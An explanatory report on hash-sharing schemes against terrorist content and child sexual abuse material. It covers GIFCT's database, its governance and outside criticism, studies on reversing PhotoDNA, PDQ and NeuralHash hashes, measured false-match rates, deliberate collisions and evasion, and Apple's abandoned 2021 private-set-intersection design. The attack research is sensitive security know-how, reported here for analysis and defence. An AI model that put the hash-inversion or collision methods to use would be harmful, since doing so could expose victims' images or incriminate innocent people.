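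Four behavioural labels describe what an item does: imminent credible threats, graphic violence, recruitment and instruction, and glorification of terrorist acts. They let companies share hashes even when they disagree about what terrorism is. A company that removes graphic violence but tolerates much political speech can act on the violence label and ignore the others. GIFCT says it set the thresholds where members broadly agree. The rules still depend partly on whether a terrorist or violent extremist produced the item.

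However, the new rules require more judgement from company staff. Under the original rule, a reviewer had to recognise the work of a listed group. To apply a behavioural label, a reviewer has to decide whether a video glorifies an attack or only reports it, and reasonable reviewers may disagree.

### The figures at the end of 2025

GIFCT publishes annual figures on the database's contents. The picture changed little during 2025:

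| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | about 2.3 million | about 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | about 408,000 | about 408,000 |
| Distinct images | about 330,000 | about 329,000 |
| Distinct videos | about 78,000 | about 79,000 |
| Distinct texts | about 200 | about 200 |
| Share of hashes with a behavioural label | about 91% | about 92% |
| Share of hashes with feedback from members | about 2% | about 2% |

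The database holds about six hashes for each distinct item. Members can hash one item in several formats, and each altered version of a reposted video may need its own hash. By incident label, a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, accounts for 119,764 hashes and Christchurch for 90,772, while an attack on a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, accounts for three.

Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items stayed the same. Most of the new hashes may have been for other versions of known items, or members may have withdrawn about as many items as they added. Either way, the total number of hashes is a poor measure of how much new terrorist material members have found.

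More than four years after GIFCT opened the database to manifestos and PDFs, only about 0.05 percent of its distinct items were texts. Terrorists may produce fewer documents than pictures, and few documents may be severe enough to qualify. Hashing also works less well for text, because re-saving a PDF can completely change its cryptographic hash even though the words are the same.

A platform can catch lightly edited copies by extracting the words and comparing short runs of them, for example by hashing every run of three consecutive words. A 1,000-word manifesto contains 998 such runs, and changing one word in the middle alters three, so 995 still match. But a translation or thorough paraphrase shares almost no runs with the original, so a list of 200 texts works mainly against people who repost famous manifestos.

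About 76 percent of the behavioural labels, roughly 1.7 million hashes, mark glorification of terrorist acts, the category that is hardest to judge. Graphic violence accounts for 16 percent, recruitment and instruction for 6 percent, and imminent credible threats for 2 percent. Much of the glorification category may be obvious propaganda from known groups, in which case the label causes few disputes, but outsiders cannot examine the items to check.

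Members can record whether they agree with an entry's labels and its inclusion in the database. This feedback is the closest thing GIFCT has to routine checking, but only about 2 percent of hashes, or some 48,000, had any at the end of 2025. GIFCT had run workshops during 2023 to encourage members to give more (GIFCT 2024).

GIFCT reports that the vast majority of the feedback agreed with the entries. This is much weaker evidence than the Concentrix audit of NCMEC's list, which covered every item, because about 98 percent of GIFCT's hashes received no feedback. Those hashes may be just as accurate, but no company other than the submitter has recorded an opinion on them. GIFCT also does not explain how members choose which hashes to comment on, and if they mostly choose famous propaganda, they will mostly agree.

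### When the original is gone

A company may withdraw a hash because a review finds that the item does not meet the inclusion rules, another member objects, or people have started using the content differently. It may also do so because it no longer has the original, since privacy laws require companies to delete removed content after a limited period. GIFCT lets each company decide whether to withdraw the hash when it deletes the content.

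If the company withdraws the hash, the database may lose a correct entry, and other members will stop finding copies of the file. If the company leaves the hash in place, nobody can check it against the original file.

Suppose a company hashes a video in 2023 and deletes its copy a year later. In 2026 another member finds a match that turns out to be a harmless news report. Without the original video, nobody can tell whether the first company wrongly listed a news report or correctly listed a propaganda video that the news report happens to resemble. In the first case the right fix is to remove the hash, but in the second it is to keep the hash and perhaps tighten the match threshold.

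An audit like the one Concentrix did for NCMEC would therefore be difficult for GIFCT. Concentrix's moderators worked at one facility that held all the files. Auditors of the terrorist-content database would have to visit the contributing companies one at a time, and they could not examine any item that the contributing company had deleted. GIFCT also could not rehash such an item with a better hash function.

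### Who controls the list

Three of GIFCT's four founders, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, have permanent seats on its governing Operating Board. The fourth, Twitter (now X), left in 2025. GIFCT changed its bylaws in 2024 so that the other members could elect up to two companies to the board each year, and they chose Discord and Twitch for 2026. The founders therefore had three of the five votes. In November 2026 GIFCT (2026) opened another elected seat, so elected companies will be able to match the founders in number once members fill it.

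The founders also have influence through funding, because the board has provided GIFCT's operating budget. GIFCT received about $3.8 million in contributions in 2025 and spent about $3.2 million, of which $215,588 went to the database and incident response together. That sum is small because members bear the cost of finding, reviewing and hashing the content themselves. GIFCT introduced compulsory membership fees in 2025, which may eventually make it less dependent on the founders.

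An Independent Advisory Committee has advised the board since 2020, when its members elected Bjørn Ihler, a survivor of the 2011 attack on the Norwegian island of Utøya, as chair (GIFCT, 2020). The committee reports annually on GIFCT's priorities and performance but cannot overrule the board or change the inclusion rules. Its members have asked for more influence. In one report to the board, the committee recommended that GIFCT consult it early about the date, place and agenda of GIFCT's summit. Its chair, Jonathan Russell, wrote in 2026 that the committee unanimously wanted "more dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with GIFCT and the board.

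According to GIFCT's *Governance*, civil society must hold a majority on the committee, and the chair must come from outside government. Only governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that commit themselves to internet freedom, may join. The page listed ten civil-society members, six governments and two intergovernmental bodies. A later version repeated the rules but listed only three civil-society members beside the same eight public bodies. Even with Russell counted as civil society, public bodies outnumbered civil society by two to one.

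In November 2026, GIFCT replaced the committee with an Independent Advisory Council, describing the change as a move towards a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model". A flexible body could bring in specialists on a particular hash format or conflict when GIFCT needs them, but it could also be easier to ignore than a committee with fixed members and a duty to report every year.

Membership is voluntary, so the database's coverage changes as companies join and leave. GIFCT had 44 members by November 2026. Seven joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic. GIFCT did not name Anthropic among the companies connected to the database at the end of that year. Members also receive research, briefings and alerts about attacks, so Anthropic's joining is not evidence that AI developers have begun matching terrorist content against the hashes.

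According to GIFCT, X left to concentrate on its own safety work. X used the database in 2024, but only members have access, so a video that other companies have hashed can now reach X without a check against the shared list. X may still recognise the video with its own tools. GIFCT has not explained in its annual report what happened to the hashes X contributed, or who would review them if another member objected.

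### Outside reviews and objections

Civil society groups objected to the database's secrecy early on. In February 2019, a group of organisations wrote to members of the European Parliament, which was considering a law on terrorist content that would encourage companies to use such tools. They pointed out that the public knew almost nothing about what the companies blocked through the database or how often the companies made mistakes. They argued that lawmakers should not rely on a tool that nobody outside the companies had assessed.

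Another group of organisations, including Human Rights Watch, wrote to GIFCT's first executive director in July 2020. They worried that governments on the advisory committee could use the committee to press for removals that no court had ordered. They also wanted independent scrutiny of the database and warned that companies were deleting evidence of war crimes.

GIFCT has met some of these demands. It publishes its inclusion rules, the number of items of each type and the share of hashes under each label, and it limits which governments may give advice. The published figures show how members label entries but not whether the labels are correct. Independent researchers still cannot check a sample of entries or estimate an error rate because GIFCT has not given them access to the database.

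On the advice of civil society groups, GIFCT also commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published it in July 2021. BSR assessed GIFCT's potential effects on human rights but did not audit the database's entries. The people it consulted widely believed that the narrow inclusion rules reflected a bias in counterterrorism, with too much attention to Islamist extremism and too little to white supremacists.

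Because of this bias, companies might leave up material from white supremacists, and wrongful enforcement might mostly affect Muslims. Just Security raised the second concern and quoted a Twitter employee who said that aggressive enforcement against Islamic State can also flag innocent accounts, such as Arabic-language broadcasters. The employee was describing enforcement in general, so the remark supports the concern but doesn't show that the shared hashes caused any errors.

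GIFCT responded to BSR that month by adding manifestos, branded PDFs and web addresses to its rules. It says it widened the rules partly to correct the bias towards Islamist extremism. The change in the database's contents is harder to measure, because GIFCT breaks them down by behaviour and incident but not by ideology. The labels for three far-right attacks, in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo, cover about 169,000 hashes, or 7 percent of the total, so far-right material makes up at least that share and could make up far more.

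BSR's assessment also led to changes in governance. GIFCT adopted a human rights policy in 2022 and credits the assessment with prompting the elected board seats, though the first elected companies joined the board more than four years after BSR reported. BSR later worked with GIFCT to train members and review the human rights commitments of 11 platforms in 2024 and five in 2025. This later work makes BSR a poor choice to judge whether GIFCT has carried out the recommendations, though it doesn't undermine the 2021 assessment.

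Researchers from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), at the University of Maryland, led a review of the database in 2024. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* describes a plan for about five meetings between April and October to examine the inclusion rules, look for gaps and suggest additions. Company representatives and experts from six government and civil society organisations took part. START's team then wrote a report on the state of the database, how members used it and how well the rules worked.

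The review recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT promised to carry them out during 2025, according to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. GIFCT drew on the findings when it undertook to identify and remove the obstacles that kept members from giving feedback. A year later, the share of hashes with feedback was still about 2 percent. The review had no visible effect on this measure, though GIFCT may have improved other things.

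START's report was also a review from within the scheme. GIFCT convened the group, and its members supplied much of the information. START's website also lists the 2021 paper by Braniff and colleagues, which GIFCT had published in its report on widening the inclusion rules. People who know a system well are often the best at improving it, but testing whether its entries are correct requires access to the files, which meetings cannot replace.

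In 2026, GIFCT plans to explore sharing web addresses, analysing audio and tracing how users move between platforms. It has drawn up a non-disclosure agreement so that investigators at different companies can exchange such information. This could help them follow networks that no file hash would reveal. The shared data would also contain more information about people than hashes do, so demand for outside scrutiny is likely to grow.

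In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, a 2020 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek used "content cartel" for an arrangement in which platforms work together to remove content or users without adequate oversight. If one platform removes a post by mistake, the author can usually try another platform with different rules. When platforms share a list, one company's mistake can get the post removed from all of them, and the author may never learn that the list exists.

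Douek accepted that cooperation has benefits, since terrorists exploit the gaps between platforms and a small company may have nobody who can recognise Islamic State propaganda in Arabic. But small companies are also the least able to question what they receive, so standards set by a few large companies may become standards for everyone. She was most concerned about contested categories such as terrorist content. Cooperation against CSAM has a much firmer legal basis, and she warned against extending it to other material as if the two problems were alike.

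GIFCT's best answer to Douek is its rule that every member makes its own decision. The database works as an alert if companies review each match under their own policies, and a wrong entry then wastes only a few seconds of a reviewer's time. If companies routinely accept its classifications, it works as a common blacklist even though GIFCT never orders a removal. GIFCT could settle much of this by publishing how often members review matched content and leave it up. A rate near zero would mean either that the entries are very accurate or that reviewers defer to them, and an outside check of a sample of matches would show which.

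## Laboratory tests of perceptual hashes

Hash sharing rests on the claims that nobody can turn a hash back into the picture, so a list does little harm if it leaks, and that false matches almost never happen. Outside researchers can test both claims on legal pictures because someone leaked a working copy of PhotoDNA in 2021 and Meta publishes PDQ. They have also extracted NeuralHash from Apple devices. Apple built this 96-bit function for a scanning plan it later dropped.

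### Turning hashes back into pictures

Farid (2019), in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, told a US House committee that nobody can extract identifying information from a perceptual hash. NCMEC gives users of Take It Down a similar assurance. GIFCT's members also depend on the claim because they exchange PDQ hashes.

In *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021), Anish Athalye challenged Microsoft's statement that a PhotoDNA hash "is not reversible". He trained a neural network to reconstruct pictures from their hashes, then tested it on hashes of pictures it had never seen. He tried four training collections: celebrity portraits from the public CelebA dataset, everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, 100,000 pictures from Reddit, and a mixture of the three. The reconstructions showed rough body shapes and faces, and he compared their quality to thumbnails. They were best when the training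 pictures resembled the original, but the network trained on everyday scenes could also produce a face from the hash of a face.

Athalye gave no numerical score, so readers have to judge the reconstructions by eye. He picked most of his examples for their quality and added five random ones. The examples show that much of a picture can be reconstructed from some PhotoDNA hashes, but not from how many.

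Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, tested whether images could be reconstructed from their hashes under PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and aHash, a simple function that works like the three-by-three example. They trained their models on only 1,000 CelebA portraits, using modest hardware, and tested them on other portraits from the same set. The reconstructions often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and some of the background.

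The team scored each reconstruction by hashing it and its original and measuring the share of bits that matched. The average across the three functions they used for scoring was 75 percent for aHash, 74 percent for PhotoDNA, 66 percent for NeuralHash and 60 percent for PDQ. They concluded that people should protect hashes almost as carefully as the original pictures.

Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because two unrelated hashes agree on about half their bits by chance. Hawkes and colleagues mistakenly treat a score of 50 percent as recovery of half the picture's features. Portraits also resemble one another more than random pictures do, and the team doesn't report how a reconstruction scores against the wrong person's portrait. Without that figure, it's hard to tell how much of the match came from the hash and how much from what the network had learned about typical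 celebrity portraits.

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on handwritten digits, CelebA portraits, and STL-10, a more varied set of photographs. One of their measures was structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. PhotoDNA averaged 0.79 on the digits, 0.57 on the portraits and 0.41 on STL-10. On the portraits, PDQ scored 0.44 and NeuralHash 0.29, and both scored lower on STL-10.

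They judged that inversion had failed on the varied photographs and that even the best reconstructed portraits could not be used to recognise the person. In their view, the hashes protect privacy well enough.

### Why the studies disagree

The two 2024 studies agree more in their measurements than in their conclusions. Both recovered more information from PhotoDNA hashes than from PDQ or NeuralHash hashes, which makes sense because a PhotoDNA hash has 1,152 bits, while a PDQ hash has 256 and a NeuralHash hash has 96. Madden and colleagues also found portraits easier to recover than varied scenes, as one would expect when every picture has a face in the middle.

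The researchers mainly disagree about what counts as success. For Athalye and for Hawkes and colleagues, a reconstruction succeeds if it resembles the original. For Madden and colleagues, it succeeds if you can tell who is in it. A blurry picture of a woman with long dark hair passes the first test but not the second. Madden and colleagues don't describe any experiment in which people or face-recognition software tried to match the faces, so this part of their conclusion seems to rest on looking at the results.

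They also attribute Athalye's success to his using only CelebA portraits, but his account lists the everyday scenes and the Reddit pictures too. Their failure on varied photographs may therefore be due more to their network or its training than to any limit on what can be recovered from the hash. A failed inversion is weak evidence that a hash is safe, because someone with more data may do better.

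A PhotoDNA hash limits how much of a picture the network can recover, because it takes up 144 bytes, whereas an uncompressed grey picture 100 pixels square takes up 10,000. The network fills in most of the missing detail with whatever usually appears in such pictures, so a sharp, convincing face may belong to the wrong person or to nobody in particular.

In the preprint *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), of Ghent University and KU Leuven, mathematically describe a function that gives the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test pictures. They used this description to recover the rough shapes in a picture from its hash. They say this disproves the claim that PhotoDNA is irreversible, which is correct if "irreversible" means that the hash reveals nothing about what the picture looked like.

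According to the trade publication CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the preprint's attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use. The article doesn't specify which ones, so the confirmation may not cover the reconstructions.

### What a leaked list would reveal

Someone who obtained a list of PhotoDNA hashes could probably recover the general composition of many of the pictures, including where the bodies are, which areas are light or dark, and sometimes a face of roughly the right type. This would rarely be enough to identify a stranger, but it might be enough for someone who already suspects who is in the picture, such as a former partner. None of these studies tested abuse images. Results improve when the training pictures resemble the ones being reconstructed, so tests on celebrity portraits may understate the risk.

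Anyone with a leaked list could also learn whether a picture they already have is on it by hashing the picture and comparing the result with the list, without inverting any hashes.

Take It Down is the most delicate case because its users may submit hashes of unpublished pictures. The service uses PDQ, whose hashes revealed less of the original picture than PhotoDNA's in both studies. Hawkes and colleagues nevertheless advise people to use such services only if a picture is already online or they have serious reason to expect it soon. This advice has a drawback, because the service is most useful before a picture spreads. The team wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 about the assurance on its website. They report that they received no reply and that the website did not change.

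A leaked list of terrorist propaganda would matter less, because its makers wanted everyone to see it.

### The origin of "1 in 50 billion"

The usual figure for PhotoDNA's false-match rate, 1 in 50 billion, started as a target. In 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid agreed on the requirements for a system to find abuse images. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a 2026 conference paper by two of the Belgian researchers, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, quotes them. The system had to analyse a picture in under two milliseconds, misclassify no more than one picture in 50 billion as abuse, classify abuse pictures correctly at least 99 percent of the time, and extract no identifiable content.

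An interviewer on SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021) read Farid the same list and suggested that the terms were set up to fail. Farid agreed and said that any one of them would have been impossible with the technology of the time "and even today". He was referring to the problem the companies had originally set themselves, which he thought was the wrong one, not to PhotoDNA.

By 2019 Farid was presenting the target as PhotoDNA's actual performance. He told the House committee that PhotoDNA had an "expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion", but he didn't describe any test. The European Commission repeated the number in its 2023 review of scanning, as an estimate "based on testing". A case study from the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children (ICMEC) gives a rate of 1 in 10 billion.

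PhotoDNA's early record could not have established either number. In 2011 its supporters said it had scanned more than two billion pictures without a false positive. At a true rate of one in a billion, two billion scans would still have had about a 14 percent chance of producing no false positives.

It is also unclear whether the figure is a rate per picture checked or per comparison, since a platform compares each upload with every entry on its list. If it means one false match per 50 billion pictures, a service with a billion uploads a day, which is Farid's figure for Facebook, would have one false match every 50 days. If it means one per 50 billion comparisons, and the list has 200,000 entries, the same service would make 200 trillion comparisons and get 4,000 false matches a day.

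### Measured false matches

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran PhotoDNA and NeuralHash on 202,599 CelebA portraits and compared the hashes across all of the roughly 20.5 billion pairs. They counted a false match when the hashes matched but the pictures clearly looked different. Microsoft doesn't disclose PhotoDNA's match threshold, so they used two thresholds that earlier research had recommended. For NeuralHash, they counted only identical hashes as matches.

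| | False matches | Rate per pair compared | Portraits involved | Similar portraits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, stricter threshold | 1 | 1 in 20.5 billion | 2 (0.001%) | 24% |
| PhotoDNA, looser threshold | 32 | 1 in 640 million | 64 (0.03%) | 18% |
| NeuralHash, identical hashes | 12 | 1 in 1.7 billion | 24 (0.01%) | 65% |

The third column is the number of pairs divided by the number of false matches. The fourth column gives what Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call false positive rates, which are percentages of pictures rather than pairs.

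The earlier research had reported that PhotoDNA produced no false matches at these thresholds and caught more than 99 percent of copies.

Pictures without people gave no false matches with either function. Faces cause false matches because they are so alike. Across varied pictures, each bit of a good hash should be 1 about half the time. Each of NeuralHash's 96 bits was 1 in 35 to 65 percent of the pictures without people, but for portraits 30 bits fell outside that range. Portraits are therefore concentrated in a small part of the possible hashes. At the stricter threshold, PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits distinguished portraits about as well as 34 ideal bits would.

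Blurring made false matches more common. Among heavily blurred portraits, 588 shared a NeuralHash value with a different portrait, compared with 24 among the unblurred ones. This is relevant to CSAM because offenders are likely to blur faces to hide their identity, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note.

The table's last column needs more caution. Some of the 4,629 portraits that should have matched are separate photographs taken in nearly the same pose. A hash list is meant to find copies, so missing a different photograph isn't really a failure. Apple also meant to accept hashes that were close but not identical, which would have missed fewer matches but produced more false ones.

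The test set is narrow. CelebA consists mostly of photos of celebrities facing the camera, and more than 70 percent of them are white. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to CSAM to help them run a more realistic test, but none had agreed by the time they submitted the paper.

Apple reproduced all of the researchers' results and told them it was looking into solutions. Microsoft began discussions with the researchers, who write that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version currently in use.

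### The arithmetic with a measured rate

Suppose a service checks a billion uploads a day against a list of 200,000 pictures, about the number of images on NCMEC's list when Concentrix audited it. Suppose also that every upload and every listed picture is a portrait like those in CelebA. At the stricter PhotoDNA threshold, about one upload in 100,000 would falsely match a listed picture, or roughly 10,000 uploads a day. At the looser threshold, about 310,000 uploads a day would falsely match.

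Real uploads include sunsets, receipts and pets, so this estimate is far too pessimistic. If only one upload in ten and one listed picture in ten resembled those portraits, and nothing else ever matched falsely, the stricter threshold would give about 100 false matches a day. That is still 5,000 times the rate of one every 50 days. The number of false matches also grows in proportion to the length of the list, and the IWF's list had 3.2 million hashes at the end of 2025.

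On the other hand, the measured rate per comparison, 1 in 20.5 billion, is close to the claimed 1 in 50 billion, and a single false match is too little evidence to tell the two apart. If the claimed rate is per comparison, PhotoDNA may be about as accurate as its supporters have said. But that rate would then be very misleading to a legislator, who will naturally assume that it is per picture.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA misses the 2008 requirement by many orders of magnitude. This is fair for portraits, since the requirement was expressed in numbers of pictures. Their projections for larger services are harder to use. They estimate that if 100 million portraits were all compared with one another, 0.5 percent would be involved in a false match at the stricter threshold and 16 percent at the looser one. But a platform compares uploads only with its list, so the risk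 to each upload depends on the length of the list and doesn't rise as more people join the service.

Apple used a different unit for NeuralHash, claiming that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. Its system flagged an account only after several pictures matched. The 12 false matches show that the hash function is weak on faces, but they don't directly test Apple's claim about accounts.

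### Tolerance and deliberate false matches

A looser match threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. In the PhotoDNA test, the looser threshold found 294 more of the similar portraits than the stricter one and produced 31 more false matches.

Tolerance also makes it easier to create a false match on purpose. Because similar pictures have similar perceptual hashes, a near miss can show an attacker how to get closer to a match, which a near miss with a cryptographic hash can't. Removing this weakness would also remove the tolerance that makes the hash useful. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that longer hashes, which would reduce accidental matches, would also reveal more about the picture.

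Madden and colleagues tried to create false matches for 100 pictures and failed every time with all three functions. They assumed an attacker who could see only the function's hashes, had a limited number of tries and could change the picture only a little. Deryck and colleagues worked from their own mathematical description of PhotoDNA and report success rates at or near 100 percent on an ordinary laptop. Their reported results include pairs of different pictures with exactly the same hash.

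Both results can be right, because much of PhotoDNA's protection came from Microsoft keeping the method secret, and that secrecy no longer offers much security. Tests of normal use can't detect this weakness. For example, *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* covers ordinary changes and accidental matches but not deliberate attacks.

A deliberate false match could incriminate someone who receives a harmless-looking picture. Creating one requires a listed hash to target, which is another reason to keep lists confidential. The same studies also show, to varying degrees, that people can alter a listed picture so that it no longer matches.

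### What human review adds

A reviewer would probably reject most accidental false matches at a glance, since the pictures don't look alike and few of them would show anything illegal. If each took ten seconds, the 10,000 a day in the pessimistic example would need about 28 hours of work, or four people, so review is workable at a strict threshold. The 310,000 a day at the looser threshold would need more than 100 people.

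Human reviewers can't find the copies that the hash missed, and checking false matches exposes innocent people's private pictures to strangers. Reviewers are also less reliable against deliberate false matches made with legal pornography, because without the original image they may have to guess the person's age.

Meta's figures show how little one can learn about a hash function from results after review. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's reported false positive rate of 0.12 percent for 2024, after appeals, and consider it in line with their own estimates. But 0.12 percent of a billion daily uploads would be 1.2 million mistakes a day, so Meta is almost certainly counting the share of its enforcement decisions that were wrong. That rate excludes false matches that reviewers had already rejected and mistakes against innocent users who never appealed.

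The timing of the review also matters. Microsoft's *CY2024 EU CSAM Interim Regulatory Report* cites NCMEC's statement that its staff review each report it receives, but by then the picture has already left Microsoft. This review can catch a mistaken match only if a person opens the picture, because software using the same hash function would repeat the mistake.

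## Protocols for matching against a secret list

A platform that joins NCMEC's or GIFCT's scheme receives hashes it can read, and the list owner relies on contracts to keep them from everyone else. Contracts don't protect the list if the checking happens on a customer's phone. *Outside Looking In* (2022), a report on moderating encrypted services, points out that a malicious user might discover a list stored on the device.

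A readable list would give that user targets for deliberate false matches. Even someone who can't read the list can learn a good deal about it by testing items against it. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a phishing gang that poses as an ordinary user to find out which of its web pages are listed.

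If users can't read the list, they can't check what is on it. A government could have a protest poster added to a list of abuse images, and people whose phones scanned for it couldn't tell. Cryptographers have found good ways to hide a list and have made some progress on letting outsiders check one.

### Apple's 2021 design

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would look for known CSAM among photos that US customers uploaded to iCloud Photos. Other companies scan uploads on their own servers. Apple wanted to avoid examining customers' photos on its servers, so it planned to have the phone do part of the comparison.

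The design uses private set intersection, a protocol that lets two parties find out which items their private collections share without learning anything else about each other's collections. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which only Apple gets the result and the phone learns only the size of the list.

Apple first blinds the list by converting each listed hash into a point on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. It then multiplies every point by the same secret number. Nobody knows a practical way to undo the multiplication. Apple puts the blinded hashes in a table, in positions that depend on the original hashes, and fills the spare cells with random points. It includes the table in the operating system on every iPhone.

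Ordinary numbers can stand in for the points to show how the matching works. Suppose Apple's secret number is 7 and a listed hash corresponds to the number 5. The table entry is then 7 × 5 = 35. Apple also publishes its secret number multiplied by a fixed public point. If the public point is 1, it publishes 7. (With ordinary numbers this would give the secret away, but on an elliptic curve it doesn't.)

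Now a customer uploads a photo whose hash is also 5. The phone looks up the position for that hash and finds 35. It picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and calculates a hint, 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 13, and a key, 2 × 35 + 3 × 7 = 91. It uses the key to lock a small file, which Apple calls a safety voucher, and uploads the voucher and the hint, but not the key. Apple multiplies the hint by its secret number, gets the key, 7 × 13 = 91, and can open the voucher.

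Suppose instead that the photo's hash is 6 and its position in the table happens to hold the same 35. The key is still 91, but the hint is 2 × 6 + 3 × 1 = 15, and Apple gets 105, which doesn't open the voucher. The phone does the same calculations either way, so it can't tell whether the photo matched.

Apple still can't see the photo after opening the voucher, because the small copy inside is encrypted with a second key. The phone has split that key into shares and put one in each voucher. If the key is 5, the phone could draw a line that starts at height 5 and rises by 3 with each step, then put one point from the line in each voucher, such as height 8 at step one and height 11 at step two. Lines with any starting height can pass through a single point, so one share reveals nothing about the key. Two points fix the line, and its starting height is the key. Apple uses more complicated curves,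 so it needs more than 30 matching photos to recover the key.

Apple could still count how many vouchers it had opened, so the phone also sends some dummy vouchers that open but contain useless shares. Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) gives the example of an account with 95 opened vouchers, 25 of them real matches and 70 dummies. For that account, Apple couldn't recover the key or tell how many matches were real.

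Once an account passes the threshold, Apple can see the small copies of the matching photos and no others. It checks them with a second, secret hash function, and then an employee looks at them. If the employee confirms that they are CSAM, Apple closes the account and reports it to NCMEC.

Apple (2021) chose a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. In a test of 100 million ordinary photos against NCMEC's list, it found three false matches, but to be safe it assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with a million photos would have one false match on average, and more than 30 would be extraordinarily unlikely if false matches were independent. However, people take many nearly identical photos, and if one falsely matches, the rest may too. Apple's human reviewers would probably catch such a mistake.

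### Widening the list unseen

Privacy groups worried far more about what else Apple might search for than about the cryptography, which drew relatively little criticism. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) was one of many objections that month. According to Scheffler and Mayer (2023), civil society groups feared such systems would quickly expand beyond CSAM, especially under pressure from foreign governments.

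Private set intersection can't prevent improper additions to the list. It guarantees that Apple learns only about photos that match the list, whatever the list contains. Decentralized Thoughts notes that researchers in this field study how to compute securely, not whether the inputs are the right ones. Keeping the list secret from offenders also prevents everyone else from seeing improper additions.

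Apple's main answer was that no single government could control the list, which would include only hashes submitted independently by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, cited this rule when an interviewer asked whether someone could insert political content, according to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021).

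Apple's rule of matching only against hashes supplied by at least two organisations is an obstacle to a government that controls one of them. It would not stop two governments working together, and it depends on the organisations judging the pictures separately. NCMEC's platform has carried the IWF's hashes since 2019, so a hash could reach Apple from both bodies after only one of them had assessed the picture. Apple couldn't detect this from the hashes. The rule would also reduce coverage, because Apple would ignore every picture that only one organisation had found.

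Apple also said it would give all customers the same operating system, so it couldn't give a particular person or country a different list. It would publish a fingerprint of the whole blinded list, which people could compare with the one on their phones. An auditor could visit Apple to confirm that it had built the list only from the organisations' submissions. These checks would reveal if Apple changed the list, but not if an organisation submitted a picture that didn't belong on it.

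Human review addresses that weakness better. If someone put a protest poster on the list, a reviewer would recognize it and not report the account, so a government would have to coerce the reviewers as well. Apple promised to refuse any such demand, and critics had to judge whether it would keep that promise in a country that could ban iPhones.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, and in December 2022 it told the magazine WIRED that it had abandoned the plan. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained why in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted Apple to resume the work. He accepted the critics' main argument, writing that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves and that searching for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance for other kinds. Apple has instead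 relied on a feature that checks for nudity in pictures on children's devices, and it promises in *Expanded Protections* that no sign of a detection leaves the device.

### Proving something about a hidden list

Researchers have since tried to let outsiders check claims about a secret list instead of trusting its owner. Many of their designs use zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With a related tool, the zero-knowledge set, a list's owner publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the list's contents without disclosing them. The owner can later prove that a given item is or isn't on the list, and anyone can check the proof against the commitment. *zkSBOM* (2026) applies the idea to inventories of software components, which companies may want to keep confidential.

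Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, developed protocols for systems like Apple's that do three things:

- They certify that named outside groups approve the hash list.
- They prove that a particular lawful item isn't on the list.
- They ensure that users eventually hear about false matches on their own content.

If a newspaper feared that a government had added one of its photographs to the list, the operator could prove that the photograph wasn't there. But someone must first suspect a particular picture, and an operator that answered every request would let offenders test their own pictures. Proof that a child-safety body approved every entry also has limits, because users must then trust that body instead of Apple, and its staff may have made mistakes or come under pressure. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't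 fully resolve these problems.

The approval has to cover the whole table, including the spare cells, because a dishonest operator could hide extra entries there. A table of 250,000 cells holding a list of 200,000 hashes would have room for up to 50,000 more. Decentralized Thoughts explains that a body such as NCMEC could certify the real hashes, and the operator could then prove, without revealing them, that the table contains those hashes and that everything else is random.

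Thomas and colleagues at Google proposed a different system that gives users evidence after a match. Whoever adds an entry signs it, so a blocked user can prove where the entry came from. The operator also combines all the entries into a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. About 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry belongs to a list of a million. A user can take this evidence to a judge or a journalist, who doesn't need access to the rest of the list. Auditors whom the operator trusts can examine the entries and the original files.

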